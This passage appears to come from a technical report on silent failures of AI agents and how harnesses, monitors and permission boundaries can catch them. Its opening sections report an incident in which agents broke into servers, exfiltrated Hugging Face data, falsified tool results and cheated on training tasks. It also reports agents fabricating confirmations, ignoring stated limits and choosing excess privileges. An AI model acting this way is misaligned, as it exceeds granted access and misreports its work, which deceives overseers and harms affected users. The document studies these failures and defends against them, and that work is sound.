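All of these were small tests that were easy to spot. The investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier part of its trace. They expect the real number of falsified traces to be somewhat higher, because their search missed at least one case they knew about and a careful forgery would be harder to find than a crude one.

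OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with 96 falsified traces, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. Wijk and colleagues guess that a scorer would have used the same traces they were given.

An append-only log stops an agent from changing an entry later, but it wouldn't have prevented this kind of forgery because the result was already false when the harness recorded it. The harness would need a second source for what happened, such as the records of the server that received the command.

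### What the records could not settle

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator rights over the server that held it. The agents could have deleted or edited messages before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues saw only failed attempts to do so and think it unlikely that any succeeded.

They also couldn't explain why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Some outside process probably ended their runs. As a result, nobody knows whether the agents would have fooled the scorer, or what they would have done next inside Hugging Face.

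OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the investigation, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the agents' behavior in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators also had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away, so they couldn't rerun an agent with a solvable task to test whether the impossible tasks had caused the earlier attack.

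The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they could work.

OpenAI searched old traces to investigate the role of training. In one training run, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without looking at the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded for it. In one of the research model's training runs, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Such training could plausibly have led to what happened in July, but Wijk and colleagues didn't examine whether it did.

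OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

### From act to discovery

Wu recorded how long each incident stayed silent and who noticed it. For the events around the breach, the published dates give these answers:

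| What the agents did | Date | Discovery | Gap | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left a message for other agents during training | 12 May | About 26 May | 2 weeks | A team at OpenAI |
| Became administrators of the internal server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days | An alarm after the outage |
| Got internal data out of Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | 2 days | Hugging Face |
| The same act, as known to OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alarm about something else, then Hugging Face |
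| Became administrators of the rebuilt server | 13 July | 19 or 20 July | About a week | An alarm |
| Falsified tool results | 9 July | 15 or 16 August | 5 weeks | Outside investigators searching the traces |
| Cheated on training tasks | Unknown | After 20 July | Unknown | OpenAI searching old traces |

OpenAI's alarms responded to a network scan, an outage and unusual account activity, which are all effects on computers. Agents that sent less traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer. None of the alarms responded to what the agents wrote, although the agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. OpenAI had programs that read chains of thought, but they mainly covered its employees' coding agents and not its tests.

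Since the breach, OpenAI has extended this monitoring to training and testing. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious event, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools that can stop every run of a particular test at once.

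OpenAI writes that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for and doesn't report how many false alarms the monitor raises. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, even a low false-alarm rate could produce more pages than people can investigate. The rule about pausing may help more than the monitor, because the alarm on 27 June was correct and the staff understood much of what it meant, but they let the run continue.

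METR has documented dozens of similar incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has also reported cases in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

### What belongs in an incident report

METR wants AI companies to log incidents like these systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The seven questions that Wijk and colleagues answered are a good outline for a report on any incident with agents:

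- Which models were involved, and were they in regular use or only in testing?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What were their main actions, in order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal what they did?
- Did they work together?
- Did the task itself contribute to the behavior?

METR's outline for such investigations also covers whether the incident is part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training. These questions are harder to answer because they require more than the traces of one incident.

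None of these questions covers how long the incident went unnoticed or who noticed it. Readers can work out both for the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI published a timeline, but a report should state them directly. It should also estimate how much of the agents' activity the records contain. A report based on the first 285 traces could have described each one accurately and still missed about 70% of the attack-related activity.

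Most incidents need a much shorter report. For the airline's missing refund, one page could cover the agent's instructions, the refused call, the false confirmation and the number of days until the customer complained.

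## How can a system be made to fail visibly?

A fail-fast harness would have ended the airline run when the refund was refused, so finding the missing $686 wouldn't have required a customer's complaint. The fail-fast principle rests on Gray's distinction between reliability, which means not doing the wrong thing, and availability, which means doing the right thing on time. An airline agent that crashes when a refund is refused is unavailable, but it doesn't promise the customer that refund.

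In *Fail Fast*, Shore (2004) applied the idea to everyday programming and asked that software fail "immediately and visibly". His example is a function that looks up how many connections a web service may open. If the setting is missing from the configuration file, many programmers would return a default value such as 10. A developer who mistypes the setting's name then notices nothing, and customers later have slowdowns that may take days to explain. If the function stops with an error that gives the name of the missing setting and the file, the developer fixes the typo in half a minute.

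Programmers make failures visible with assertions, short pieces of code that check a condition and raise an error if it is false. Shore finds them most useful where one part of a program relies on another, which is also where Wu's longest failures occurred. Shore would leave assertions on after release, because an error that a customer runs into has already got past the tests and will be hard to reproduce.

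A harness can contain assertions about the agent, such as the rule that blocks the airline's confirmation when the write call behind it has failed. But Shore doesn't want users to face a bare crash, so in his design a general error handler pages an administrator and the program moves on to the next item. That way, one failed booking doesn't stop the agent from serving other customers.

A program can also fail too fast. In *Fail Fast and User Interaction* (Shore, 2005), a reader named Dave Kipfer objects that if several settings are missing, the user has to fix them one failure at a time. The obvious fix is to check all the settings at the start and list the missing ones. An airline harness could likewise check the agent's permissions before the first write call, which would have shown that this account can't pay refunds.

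### Passing on the cause

An error message also has to arrive intact, unlike the bare "HTTP 502" from Wu's evening digest. Wu (2026) concluded in *When Errors Become Narratives*, the full study of those incidents, that every layer must preserve the original cause. Each program can add its own context, as in "evening digest failed: backup provider refused the request: free daily quota used up".

Retries can also hide a cause. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* describes a file-copying function that retries for an hour before giving up. It recommends that each layer define what counts as a failure and then fail as often as it needs to. Retries multiply across layers. If three layers each make three attempts, an operation that keeps failing at the lowest layer runs 27 times before the top layer reports a failure.

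It matters a great deal whether a language model's failed tool call carries an error status. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to call tools that never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's result couldn't support or attributed the failure to a restriction that didn't exist.

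None of the answers were dishonest when the tool returned the status "error", but 45.3% were when it returned "ok" with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]". The rate across all eight types of failure was 14.1%. The zero rate may not hold in other tasks, because each question here needed only one value from one tool. In a longer task with several requests, like the airline run, a model can still overlook an explicit error.

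When the researchers added one instruction requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" as the retrieval status before answering, dishonest answers fell from 97 to 6 out of 688. None of the nine agent frameworks they checked had standard instructions that covered what the model should do when a tool fails.

### Fallbacks that look normal

Shore's default of 10 is a fallback, something a program does when its first method fails. A fallback is dangerous when its output looks like normal output. In one of Wu's incidents, a program searched three locations for the file containing its filter list, found it in none of them, and ran unfiltered for five days. It logged this, but nobody read the entry. The tests passed because they used the same wrong file locations.

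A fallback should be obvious in the output. When Wu's weekly review failed, a message reading "no review this week, the model call failed" would have been better than a page of leftover headings.

Checks need a fallback too, because they can crash. When that happens, a fail-open check lets the work continue and a fail-closed check blocks it. An automatic tool introduced the same bug into eight of Wu's scripts, which crashed a new validation step in each. The step was fail-open, so all eight scripts continued without validation. A check on refunds should probably be fail-closed, while a check on a digest's layout can be fail-open and raise an alarm.

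Wu's other defences keep error messages away from the language models, which might turn them into a story:

- Programs must write diagnostic messages to the channel meant for them, and a scanner searches the code for violations.
- Every automatic alert carries a tag, and the harness removes tagged alerts from the chat history before the model receives it.
- The agent's file tools can't write to files with a special meaning, such as the one that silenced it for 13 hours.
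- Material from outside carries a label that rates how credible its source is.
- Instructions to the models forbid invented facts and list phrases from past fabrications.

After these changes, the kinds of claim Wu had targeted, such as long chains of causes, appeared 53% to 92% less often in one nightly job. The drop may overstate the improvement, because the model was instructed to avoid such wording and may have kept some of the false claims in different words.

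### Reading back a write

A write call can succeed and still return an error. If a refund request times out, the bank may have paid before the connection broke, and an agent that simply tries again may pay twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a wrapper around tool calls that deals with this:

1. The harness makes the write call with a code that identifies the operation, so that a server that supports such codes can recognise a repeat.
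2. If the response is unclear, the harness waits briefly and reads the state back.
3. It compares the state with a postcondition, a statement of what must be true if the call worked. The result is true, false or unknown.
4. If the result is true, the harness reports success. If it is false, the harness repeats the call. If it is unknown, the harness waits and reads again.

The third outcome is necessary because many databases keep several copies of their data, and a copy may not contain the change yet. A harness that treated a delayed change as a failure would repeat a write that had worked.

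The postcondition has to cover the action's whole effect. For an invoice, Mansoor and colleagues check that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount, because a partial write can leave a row with fields missing. Parts of the effect are easy to leave out, as in their other test task, which includes sending exactly one welcome message. The postcondition they give covers only the customer's status and activation time.

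For the airline, the postcondition might be that the booking shows 18 May and the payment system shows a new refund of $686 to the original card. The refund must be new because the customer may also have received one last year. The harness should read the state back even when an API reports success, because the API may have completed only part of the work.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in 300 runs with Gemini Flash-Lite, using two simulated tasks with deliberate faults. They report significantly fewer duplicate actions and about the same success rate. Results from one small model and two tasks are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere. The method also requires someone to write a postcondition for each kind of action.

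### A success code and a wrong number

Reading data back after a write works as a check because the harness has the expected result to compare it with. When an agent queries data, such as the number of records that match a search, neither the agent nor the harness has the correct answer in advance. The API (the interface through which one program requests data from another) can therefore return a wrong number that looks plausible.

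In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and 11 returned a success code with a wrong result at least once. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search. Six of the 14 APIs whose page sizes the researchers could test returned fewer records per page than requested, with no error. Three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. The worst count came from ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

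Their system, SilentGuard, detects such results with invariants. An invariant is a property that must hold whenever a system works correctly, so a breach proves a fault. The main one is the count identity:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose 120 records match A, and 30 of them also match B. The agent asks for "A and B", but the API ignores B and returns 120. The harness then sends two more queries, one for A alone and one for "A and not B". The counts for "A and B" and "A and not B" should add up to the count for A alone, which is 120. If the API ignores the second condition again, they add up to 240. If it handles "not B" correctly, it returns 90, and they add up to 210. The original count of 120 would pass this check only if the API found no records for "A and not B", in which case 120 would normally be the right answer to the original query.

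SilentGuard repeats this test for every condition in the search. If a result fails, the harness resends the agent's request once. If the new result also fails, the harness removes the number and tells the agent that the count couldn't be verified. The agent may then try a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined. If it reports a count that hasn't passed the test, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, the harness itself answers that the count cannot be determined.

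Other requests need other invariants, for example that every record in a filtered list matches the filter, or that a request uses only parameters listed in the API's documentation. Where no exact rule exists, SilentGuard uses patterns learned from earlier good responses. These patterns can be wrong, so a response that breaks one only triggers a warning.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested SilentGuard with seven open models on a synthetic catalogue of 400 records. Each of 36 tasks asked how many records match two or three conditions. The researchers ran every task twice under each of six faults, and the faults repeated on every call. These are the average rates of wrong answers:

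| Set-up | Evidence of the fault | Agent told it may abstain | Harness decides | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | No | No | No | 74.0% |
| General caution in the instructions | No | Yes | No | 73.3% |
| Warning after a failed check | Yes | No | No | 70.1% |
| Warning, and the model may abstain | Yes | Yes | No | 18.2% |
| Harness blocks what an LLM judge suspects | No | Yes | Yes | 70.8% |
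| SilentGuard | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.7% |

Evidence here means a test result that shows the response can't be right. The LLM judge in the fifth row had only the request and the response, and a wrong count looks just like a correct one, so blocking achieved almost nothing. When the same judge also received the results of the extra queries, blocking reduced wrong answers to 6.1%.

A warning alone also had little effect. The agents noticed it, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it, but they usually reported the number anyway. Permission to answer "cannot be determined" made a large difference when the agents also had a warning, and none when they did not. With both, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% for the best model to 59% for the worst.

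Enforcement removed most of this variation, and no model gave more than 3.7% wrong answers with SilentGuard. Hiding the failed count seems to matter. In another version, the harness accepted only verified counts but left failed ones visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. Many agents kept changing the query until one passed the test and then reported its count, even though that query answered a different question.

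The newer commercial models needed a guard too. Without one, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of the faulty runs, more than any of the open models. A warning with permission to abstain lowered this to 2.3%, but two other models in the same family, Terra and Luna, still gave wrong answers in 35.9% and 45.1% of the faulty runs. With SilentGuard, the rate was at or below 1.4% for all three. Genentech, where the researchers ran these tests, doesn't allow them to publish the logs, so outsiders can't check these figures.

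A simpler guard did just as well on real APIs. Dip and colleagues gave the open models documentation for nine public APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Using only the part of SilentGuard that rejects parameters the API doesn't document gave 21.0% wrong answers and 70.8% correct ones. The agent received an ordinary error before the request was sent, usually with enough information to correct the name. The problem is the same as Shore's typo in the configuration file, and API owners could fix it by rejecting unknown parameters, as five of the 15 already do.

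### Alarms on a separate route

A blocked answer protects the customer, but the people who run the agent also have to find out about the fault. During the nine-hour outage of Wu's message delivery program, the quiet-hours filter muted even the emergency channel. Wu then adopted the rule that an alarm must not depend on the part it monitors, so alerts about the delivery program now go through a different service. By the same rule, an airline shouldn't rely on the agent to report its own failed refunds.

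The program that raises the alarm can fail too. Wu's watchdog now updates a file at regular intervals, and an independent job checks the file's age. That job could also stop. One way to avoid an endless chain of monitors is to send a person a short daily message stating how many checks ran, provided the person would notice if it didn't come.

Some failures, such as Wu's unscheduled daily analysis, produce nothing that would trigger an alarm. Wu therefore built a program that compares the list of jobs that should exist with the computer's actual schedule. At first the program also corrected the differences it found, but a bug made it create duplicate entries three times, so audits in Wu's system are now read-only.

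### Testing an alarm by causing the fault

A check that always passes may mean that nothing is wrong or that the check is broken. The 67 checks in Wu's system that ran empty code had passed every day for months. They were discovered because Wu tests each new check by deliberately breaking whatever it is supposed to protect. One new check still passed after this, and the investigation uncovered the other 66 or so.

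Wu found other useless checks in the same way. Some searched the program's code for a certain phrase and always found it, because the phrase also appeared in the text of the check. The summary of results also had a bug. It counted checks that had failed but not checks that had crashed, so it reported that every rule held even when some checks had crashed.

The airline could test its guard against false confirmations like this:

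1. On a test copy of the systems, make the refund call return an error.
2. Run the agent and see whether the harness blocks the confirmation.
3. See whether the alert reaches the person on duty, with the original error message in it.
4. Remove the fault and run the agent again. The confirmation should go out and the alarm should stay quiet.
5. Repeat the test with a refund call that reports success but pays nothing, and with a guard that crashes.

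The fourth step is easy to forget, but it matters because a guard that blocks everything would pass the first three. The whole test is also worth repeating whenever the harness changes.

Wu once ran 16 such tests together. Ten recreated past incidents and six were meant to find blind spots. The system missed some at first and detected all 16 only after Wu added checks for those.

### Wu's audit

Wu also examined how the checks performed in 15 real incidents. The system's daily audit, as it stood before each incident, would have fully caught none of them and given a partial warning of two. The checks that Wu added afterwards would block at least half of the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases. In 12 cases, the audit missed the problem because it had no check for that kind of problem. Wu concludes that audits are good at preventing old failures from returning but don't predict new ones.

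The conclusion is plausible, but the zero is almost inevitable because a fault that the audit caught in advance would not have become a silent failure. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many failures the 827 checks prevented. The 13 out of 15 is Wu's own judgment of what the new checks would do.

Wu's record of which failures returned is better evidence. Wu turned some lessons into written rules and some of those rules into scanners, which search the whole codebase for a known mistake. No failure covered by a scanner had returned by the end of the study, although some scanners were only weeks old. Every failure that returned was one Wu had repaired in a single place.

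To find new kinds of failure, Wu spends 30 minutes a week reading the system's output as a user would, without writing any code. Wu has repeatedly found more this way than the automatic checks did.

Adding checks can introduce new failures, because a check is also software. A helper that Wu wrote to retry failed commands silently stopped 20 scripts partway through. Wu now tries to remove an old mechanism before adding a new one.

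### What stopping costs

A system that stops at every fault may be reliable but not very useful. Gray's answer was to keep a second copy of each process ready to take over within milliseconds. This works when the second copy can succeed where the first failed, but a backup agent that calls the same API would receive the same wrong count.

SilentGuard mostly responds to a fault by giving no answer. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of all calls were faulty, it would answer 67% of tasks, compared with 90% for an unguarded agent. Out of 1,000 tasks, the results would be roughly:

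| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 679 | 221 | 100 |
| SilentGuard | 648 | 22 | 330 |

SilentGuard gave 230 fewer answers, of which about 200 would have been wrong and about 30 correct. Many of the withheld correct answers probably come from a fault that affected only queries containing "not". The test uses such queries but the agents seldom did, so the harness often withheld a correct count. Without any faults, SilentGuard was as accurate as the unguarded agent (84.9%), though it needs extra queries. A faulty run took 18.9 seconds on average instead of 9.2.

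### Faults that go away

Many faults disappear if the program tries again. Gray looked at the error logs of several dozen systems and found that only one of 132 software faults came back when a second process repeated the operation. These were mature programs whose developers had already removed the more stubborn bugs.

Dip and colleagues compared SilentGuard with blind retry, which sends every call twice and keeps the second result. They used ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with several tool calls. When faults affected only the first call, agents completed 60.4% of tasks with blind retry and 47.6% with SilentGuard. The researchers had predicted that SilentGuard would do better. ToolMaze offers no exact invariants, so SilentGuard could only repeat suspicious calls and give warnings.

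When the fault was permanent, both methods did poorly (27.0% and 24.4%). Blind retry also left 89.5% of answers wrong on the real APIs, which ignore a misnamed filter every time. Worse, it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. A harness can safely repeat a call that only reads, but it should read the state back before it repeats a write.

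### Faults that pass the check

An invariant can't detect a fault that leaves it true. Suppose the API interprets B too broadly, so that 45 of the 120 records seem to match instead of 30. It then returns 45 for "A and B" and 75 for "A and not B". These still add up to 120, so the check passes even though the count is wrong.

To see how common this might be, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing SilentGuard and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much smaller drop than on the original faults. In all the remaining wrong answers, the check had found nothing. Against an API designed to give false but consistent answers, the check caught only 2.8% of wrong counts. Detecting these errors requires a second source, such as the bank's own list of refunds.

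The researchers also tried a harness that recalculates a failed count using a different method. On the new faults, it returned 49 wrong counts marked as verified, which is worse than leaving them unmarked.

The harness can also reject a correct answer. If 10 of the 120 records have no value for B, a database may count them neither as B nor as "not B". The two counts, 30 and 80, then add up to 110 instead of 120, and the check fails. The identity held in all 25 queries that the researchers tried on live APIs, but 25 successes are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 11%.

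### Too many alarms

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up across many checks. If each of Wu's 827 checks ran once a day and gave a false alarm one time in 100, they would raise about eight false alarms a day, and people would soon stop acting on them, just as Knight's staff did not act on their e-mails. At one time in 1,000, there would be fewer than one a day. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who receive the alerts, or miss critical failures.

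Partnership on AI recommends matching the level of monitoring to the stakes, how reversible the action is, and how much freedom the agent has. Issuing a refund or deleting a record justifies stopping the agent or asking a person. For a draft that someone will read anyway, a log entry is probably enough.

SilentGuard withholds a value only if the failed check's estimated false-alarm rate is at most 1%. For a learned pattern that has held in n good examples, the estimate is 1/(n + 2), so a pattern needs at least 98 examples before it can block a value. None of the patterns on ToolMaze had more than 52, so they could only produce warnings.

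Many blocked runs don't need an alarm. If the airline's harness stops a false confirmation, it can tell the customer that the change didn't go through and put the case in a queue for staff. It needs to page someone only if the queue grows quickly or nobody is working through it. One refused refund is routine, but 50 in an hour probably mean somebody has changed the agent's permissions.

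## What do defined boundaries look like in practice?

In the airline run, the refund failed because the agent's account had no permission to pay refunds. That restriction was a boundary, a limit that code outside the model enforces on what an agent may do. It stopped the payment but not the false confirmation that followed. A boundary turns an unwanted action into a refusal at a known time and place, but someone still has to decide who receives the refusal.

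### Denied unless granted

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles that university courses still teach (e.g. Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to investigate if a privilege is misused.

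Under fail-safe defaults, the system denies access unless a rule grants it. Suppose an airline lists everything its agent may do but forgets flight searches. The first customer who wants a different flight triggers an error, and somebody corrects the list. If the airline instead lists what the agent may not do and forgets cancellations, nothing looks wrong until the agent cancels a ticket. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake that refuses access is quickly detected, but one that allows access may go unnoticed in normal use.

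Two of their other principles also apply to agents. Complete mediation means the system checks every access, and designers are wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. Separation of privilege means an action needs two keys, which different people or programs can hold, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. AWS describes such a setup, in which an agent prepares a software fix that goes live only after a developer has reviewed and merged it.

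### Limits in the prompt and limits in the harness

A company can also write a limit into the agent's instructions, such as "never refund more than $200". This takes little effort, and it can cover matters that code can't easily check, such as tone. But if the model overlooks the instruction, a larger refund can go out without any error in the trace. A model can also notice a limit and ignore it, as agents did in the attack on Hugging Face and in Dip and colleagues' tests of warnings.

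Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", so instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

An enforced limit is also worth stating in the instructions. An agent told that it can't issue large refunds wastes fewer calls and can let the customer know what to expect.

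### Kinds of boundary

Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce a permission system to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Most of the boundaries below limit what it can touch. An investigator would need the log entries, but not every product records them.

| Boundary | Code that enforces it | What the agent receives | What the operator sees | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials for one task | The system the agent logs in to | "Access denied" | A refused call under that task's name | Task, credential, requested action |
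| Reading separate from writing | The account's permissions | An error on writes, while reads still work | A refused write | Arguments and missing permission |
| Allowed tools and destinations | Harness for tools, network filter for destinations | A refused call or a failed connection | A blocked call, or a request to allow a new address | Tool or address, and the rule that matched |
| Approval before consequential writes | Harness | The result, or a refusal with a reason | The exact action, with a choice to allow or refuse it | Who decided, and the text they saw |
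| Caps on steps, time and spending | Counters in the harness | No further turn | A stopped run and its last completed action | The cap and the count |
| Files the agent may not write | Operating system | "Read-only file" | A refused write | File and command |
| Conditions for handing over | Harness | An instruction to stop | A case in a queue, with its trace | The condition and what remains to be done |

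According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for what it can do, which a sandbox determines, and when it must ask, which an approval policy determines. By default, the commands it runs on a developer's computer have no network access and can write only to the active workspace, typically the project's folder. Within that folder, the `.git` directory, which holds the project's version history, is read-only. In the cloud version, the harness removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts work.

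When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, it can reach expected internet addresses, can't reach blocked ones and must ask about the rest (OpenAI, 2026). Administrators can set requirements that employees can't override. The rules for individual commands include a written justification, which helps people decide later whether a rule is still needed.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It applies the first match, even if a narrower rule conflicts with it. According to Docker's *Permissions*, Docker's agents check allow rules before ask rules. A call that matches both an ask and an allow rule therefore prompts the user in Claude Code but runs without a prompt in Docker's system. A team that copies its rules from Claude Code to Docker's system could lose an approval step without any error.

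How a user denies a tool also affects what the trace contains. If a Claude Code user denies a whole tool, the harness removes it from the model's input, so the model doesn't try to call it and the trace has no refusal. If the user denies only certain uses, the tool stays available and the harness blocks the forbidden calls. The first option avoids wasted steps, but the second shows the operator what the agent attempted, which may be more useful for an action such as cancelling tickets.

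Developers can write a hook, their own code that Claude Code runs on every tool call, to check things simple rules can't, such as whether a refund equals the difference between two fares. Anthropic says the hook receives details of the call and can return a decision. In agents built with the company's toolkit, a hook can deny a call, but Anthropic notes that a hook's approval doesn't override the deny and ask rules.

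Both products can log each decision. Claude Code's `tool_decision` event records the tool's name, the outcome and the source of the decision, with separate values for a user's temporary and permanent choices. Codex has a similar event but exports nothing until someone turns exporting on. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) also recommends recording the policies in effect at the time of each decision. Without that record, someone who finds a $300 refund in an old trace can't tell whether it broke the limit.

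### An agent that mostly reads

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. One Sunday at 2:33 a.m., an alarm went off because a model's responses were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on call decided what to do.

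This agent only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls, so the team can restrict the other 3.1% without slowing down the rest. The agent's access to cloud accounts is read-only by default, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. Each credential covers one session and one task. Timeouts, a check for stuck sessions and a cap on parallel sessions limit spending. Only people can resolve a ticket or change its severity.

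Another limit prevents duplicate reports. Agents share a record of which faults have been reported, so if ten agents notice the same fault, the team responsible for it gets one ticket instead of ten.

The team did have trouble with the agent's memory, which stores engineers' corrections and adds them to every later session. The program that collected the corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. An agent's memory needs its own write limit, because a wrong entry can affect every later run.

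This approach suits alarm investigation better than it suits most tasks. In the airline run, for example, one of the three tool calls was a write, and it was what the customer had contacted the airline for. Reads also need limits when the data is personal, so an airline's agent should be able to read only the bookings of the customer it is serving.

### Do people read what they approve?

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. To measure approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention because they see so many prompts, you have to show them a prompt they should refuse.

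Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants also stopped looking when the program they supervised behaved steadily.

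The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a language model classifies actions and blocks risky ones. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could do several times better and still miss a lot.

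The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total to 943. But these testers had already clicked through a series of prompts. Someone who sees only the few actions that a classifier flags as uncertain might do much better, though the study didn't test this.

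People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Part of the difference must be that people reject plans for reasons of taste, and those rejections are little evidence that they would spot a dangerous plan. But asking users to approve a whole refund once is probably better than asking them to approve each call that leads up to it.

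Frequent approval prompts can also lead people to remove the boundary. As of June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends deciding in advance which actions a person should review before the agent takes them, which they should review afterwards, and which need no review. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* works roughly this way. He uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches to manual approval when the work affects other teams.

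### Needless stops and missed damage

A strict limit interrupts harmless work, and a loose one lets damage through. Anthropic's classifier shows how much of one a company may have to accept to reduce the other. Its first stage is quick and errs on the side of blocking. The second stage takes another look at whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user authorized:

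| | Harmless calls blocked | Unauthorized actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 harmless calls and attempts ten unauthorized actions. On average, the first stage alone would cause 850 needless stops and miss 0.7 of the ten unauthorized actions, while both stages together would cause 40 needless stops and miss 1.7. Using the first stage alone would therefore cause 810 extra stops to prevent about one more unauthorized action. That would be worthwhile if the action deletes a customer database, but not if it deletes a temporary file. The 17% miss rate is uncertain, because nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

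If each of 200 harmless calls in a run has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, 55% of such runs will include at least one needless block. For this reason, auto mode lets the run continue after a block. It returns the refusal to the model as a tool result with a reason, and the model usually finds a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness hands control to the user, or ends the run if nobody is there.

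Codex can also use a model as the reviewer. OpenAI describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. After a refusal, the agent has to find a safer method or stop and ask. If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. When Anthropic included the explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the unauthorized actions. This fits Advani's finding that confident closing messages mislead LLM judges.

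One action that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic shows why loose limits are a problem. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. If the harness had allowed this, the billing data would have been available as requested, and the excess rights could have gone unnoticed until somebody misused them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

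### A specification for the refund agent

The table below sets limits for an airline agent that, unlike the one in the original run, may pay small refunds. The numbers are invented, and a real airline would base them on its own records. The agent may do only what the table allows.

| Action | Limit | Check | Response at the limit | Person notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to the airline's systems | One credential per conversation, valid for 30 minutes and only for this customer's bookings | Booking and payment systems check it on every call | The call fails with a reason | Security staff, after a second refusal |
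| Read bookings, search flights | 40 calls | Harness counts them | The run stops | Customer-service staff |
| Change a flight | Once per booking, to the flight and price the customer confirmed | Harness compares the call with the confirmation, then reads the booking back | Nothing changes; the agent receives the reason | Customer-service staff, if a second attempt fails |
| Refund up to $200 | Old fare minus new fare, once per booking, to the original card | Harness calculates the amount; payment system checks the card and earlier refunds | No payment; the agent receives the reason | Refund staff |
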